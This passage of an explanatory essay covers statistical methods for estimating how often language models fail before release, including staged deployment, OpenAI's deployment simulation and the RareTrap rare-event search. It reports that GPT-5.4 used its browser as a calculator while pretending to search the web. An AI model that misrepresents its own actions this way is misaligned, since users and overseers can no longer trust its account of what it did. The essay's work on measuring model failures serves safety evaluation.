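The first stage adds 1,000 exceedances and lowers the profile limit from 9,000 to about 100 per billion. The second adds 100,000 more and lowers it to about 2 per billion. The estimate has not changed, but the developer can now serve half a billion queries with an upper limit of about one expected failure.

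Staging also keeps each extrapolation near the range that researchers have checked. Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, a factor of 100, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true elicitation probability. With staging, the scored queries come from real users instead of a generator. But early users may not resemble later ones, and people trying to misuse a model may arrive only after it becomes widely available.

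With 100,000 exceedances, the bias from a curved tail can exceed the sampling error, so the developer should raise the threshold as data accumulate. Keeping the top 0.1% after the second stage gives an upper limit of about 4 per billion instead of 2. The developer also relies on three successive limits, each with a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 7.5%. Scoring also takes a lot of compute, since the second stage needs a billion extra answers at 100 per query.

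Staged release works poorly for catastrophic failures. If the developer accepts only a 1% chance of a failure during the first stage, that stage can include about 1,100 queries, assuming the failure rate is at the upper limit of 9 per million. The evaluation set already has 10,000 queries, so the first stage would add little evidence about the failure rate.

### Simulating the deployment

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI. It takes conversations with an earlier model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders count the bad answers to forecast how often they will occur after release. The same graders then measure the actual rate after release to check the forecast.

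OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, with 20 categories of bad behavior. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were roughly ten times as large.

The simulation counts failures instead of extrapolating, so its sample size limits how rare a failure it can measure. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate equivalent to 5,000 failures in a billion messages. Williams and colleagues add that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

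The forecasts also have errors that sampling intervals don't account for. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how tools behaved. The team estimates that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

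In the typical category, the failure rate also varied more within one deployment than between one model and the next, although product changes during the deployment may explain some of this. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate on average across all 20 categories than predicting that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better for behaviors whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

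These errors concern behaviors common enough to count directly. An estimate at one in a billion is affected by the same differences between test and product, and also by the error of the extrapolation. A 21-fold error would raise an upper limit of 20 failures in a billion queries to 420.

Aviation has an agreed tolerance to compare confidence limits with. OpenAI reports the accuracy of its forecasts but does not name a failure rate that would stop a release. Without a named rate, a developer can look at the interval first and then choose a tolerance that the interval meets.

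### Making rare events common

Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could sample risky conversations more often and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Suppose a filter marks 1% of conversations as risky, and the developer runs one million of these and one million of the others. The simulation then includes as many marked conversations as a random sample of 100 million would.

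If neither group produces a failure, the marked group can contribute at most 0.01 × 3 per million, or 30 failures per billion queries. But the unmarked group can still contribute about 3 per million, so the overall limit is hardly better than with a million random conversations. To get the limit of 30 per billion, the developer has to assume that unmarked conversations almost never fail, which replaces the assumption about the tail with one about the filter.

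Angell and colleagues reweight answers instead of queries, which reduces the computation needed for each risk score but does not shorten the extrapolation to the target. Schwarzer and Niekum raise another objection, that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. This matters most for models that can act through tools.

Subset simulation reaches rare events in steps. *RareTrap*, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), applies it to models that a tester can only query. The method needs a severity score for each answer, such as its length, and works as follows:

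1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and score the answers.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the highest scores. The lowest of these scores becomes the next threshold, which a random prompt passes with probability of about 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts and accept only those that still pass the threshold, until there are 1,000 again. The accepted changes follow the original distribution of prompts, restricted to those above the threshold.
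4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target severity.

After m sets of prompts, the estimated probability is 0.1^(m−1) times the share of the last set that reaches the target. Each further factor of ten takes 900 more queries, so a target with a probability of one in a billion would take nine sets and about 8,200 queries. The method does not extrapolate a curve, and it would use fewer queries than the running example.

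The researchers tested ten open-weight models for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and for answers that repeated themselves endlessly. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for answers that long. The estimated failure rates ranged from 1, meaning that every sampled prompt caused the failure, down to about 2 in 10,000, and each estimate took between 200 and 3,700 queries. The estimated rate of these long answers was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting and 3 in 10,000 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

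The study gives no confidence intervals for these estimates. In each of four settings, the researchers ran the method five times, and the average of the runs fell inside the 95% interval from ordinary random sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much smaller probabilities.

If the 1,000 prompts in each set were independent, each factor of 0.1 would have a relative random error of about 9.5%, and the nine factors together would give the one-in-a-billion estimate an error of about 28%. A 95% interval would extend by a factor of about 1.7 in each direction. But the prompts aren't independent, because each kept prompt produces nine others that resemble it. In the worst case, where they are effectively copies, the combined error is about 85%. Either way, the random error is far smaller than in any of the extrapolated intervals.

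The larger uncertainty comes from the prompts. RareTrap builds them by turning random numbers into tokens using a second, small model, and most are unreadable strings of characters from several scripts. Replacing the small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the estimated probability of an overlong answer was 55% with one small model and 0.9% with another. The researchers therefore describe the probabilities as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often failures happen in deployment.

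To estimate a deployment rate, a developer would need a way to make small random changes to realistic queries without changing their distribution. A fixed collection of logged conversations does not provide this. A language model that writes user queries might, but the estimate would depend on how closely its queries match those of real users.

The stepwise search also depends on where it starts. If one prompt in 100,000 is of a dangerous kind, the first 1,000 prompts will include none of that kind 99% of the time. The search can still find them later if small changes to other high-scoring prompts lead there. If the only route passes through low-scoring prompts, the search can miss the failures, and repeated runs that all miss them will give similar estimates.
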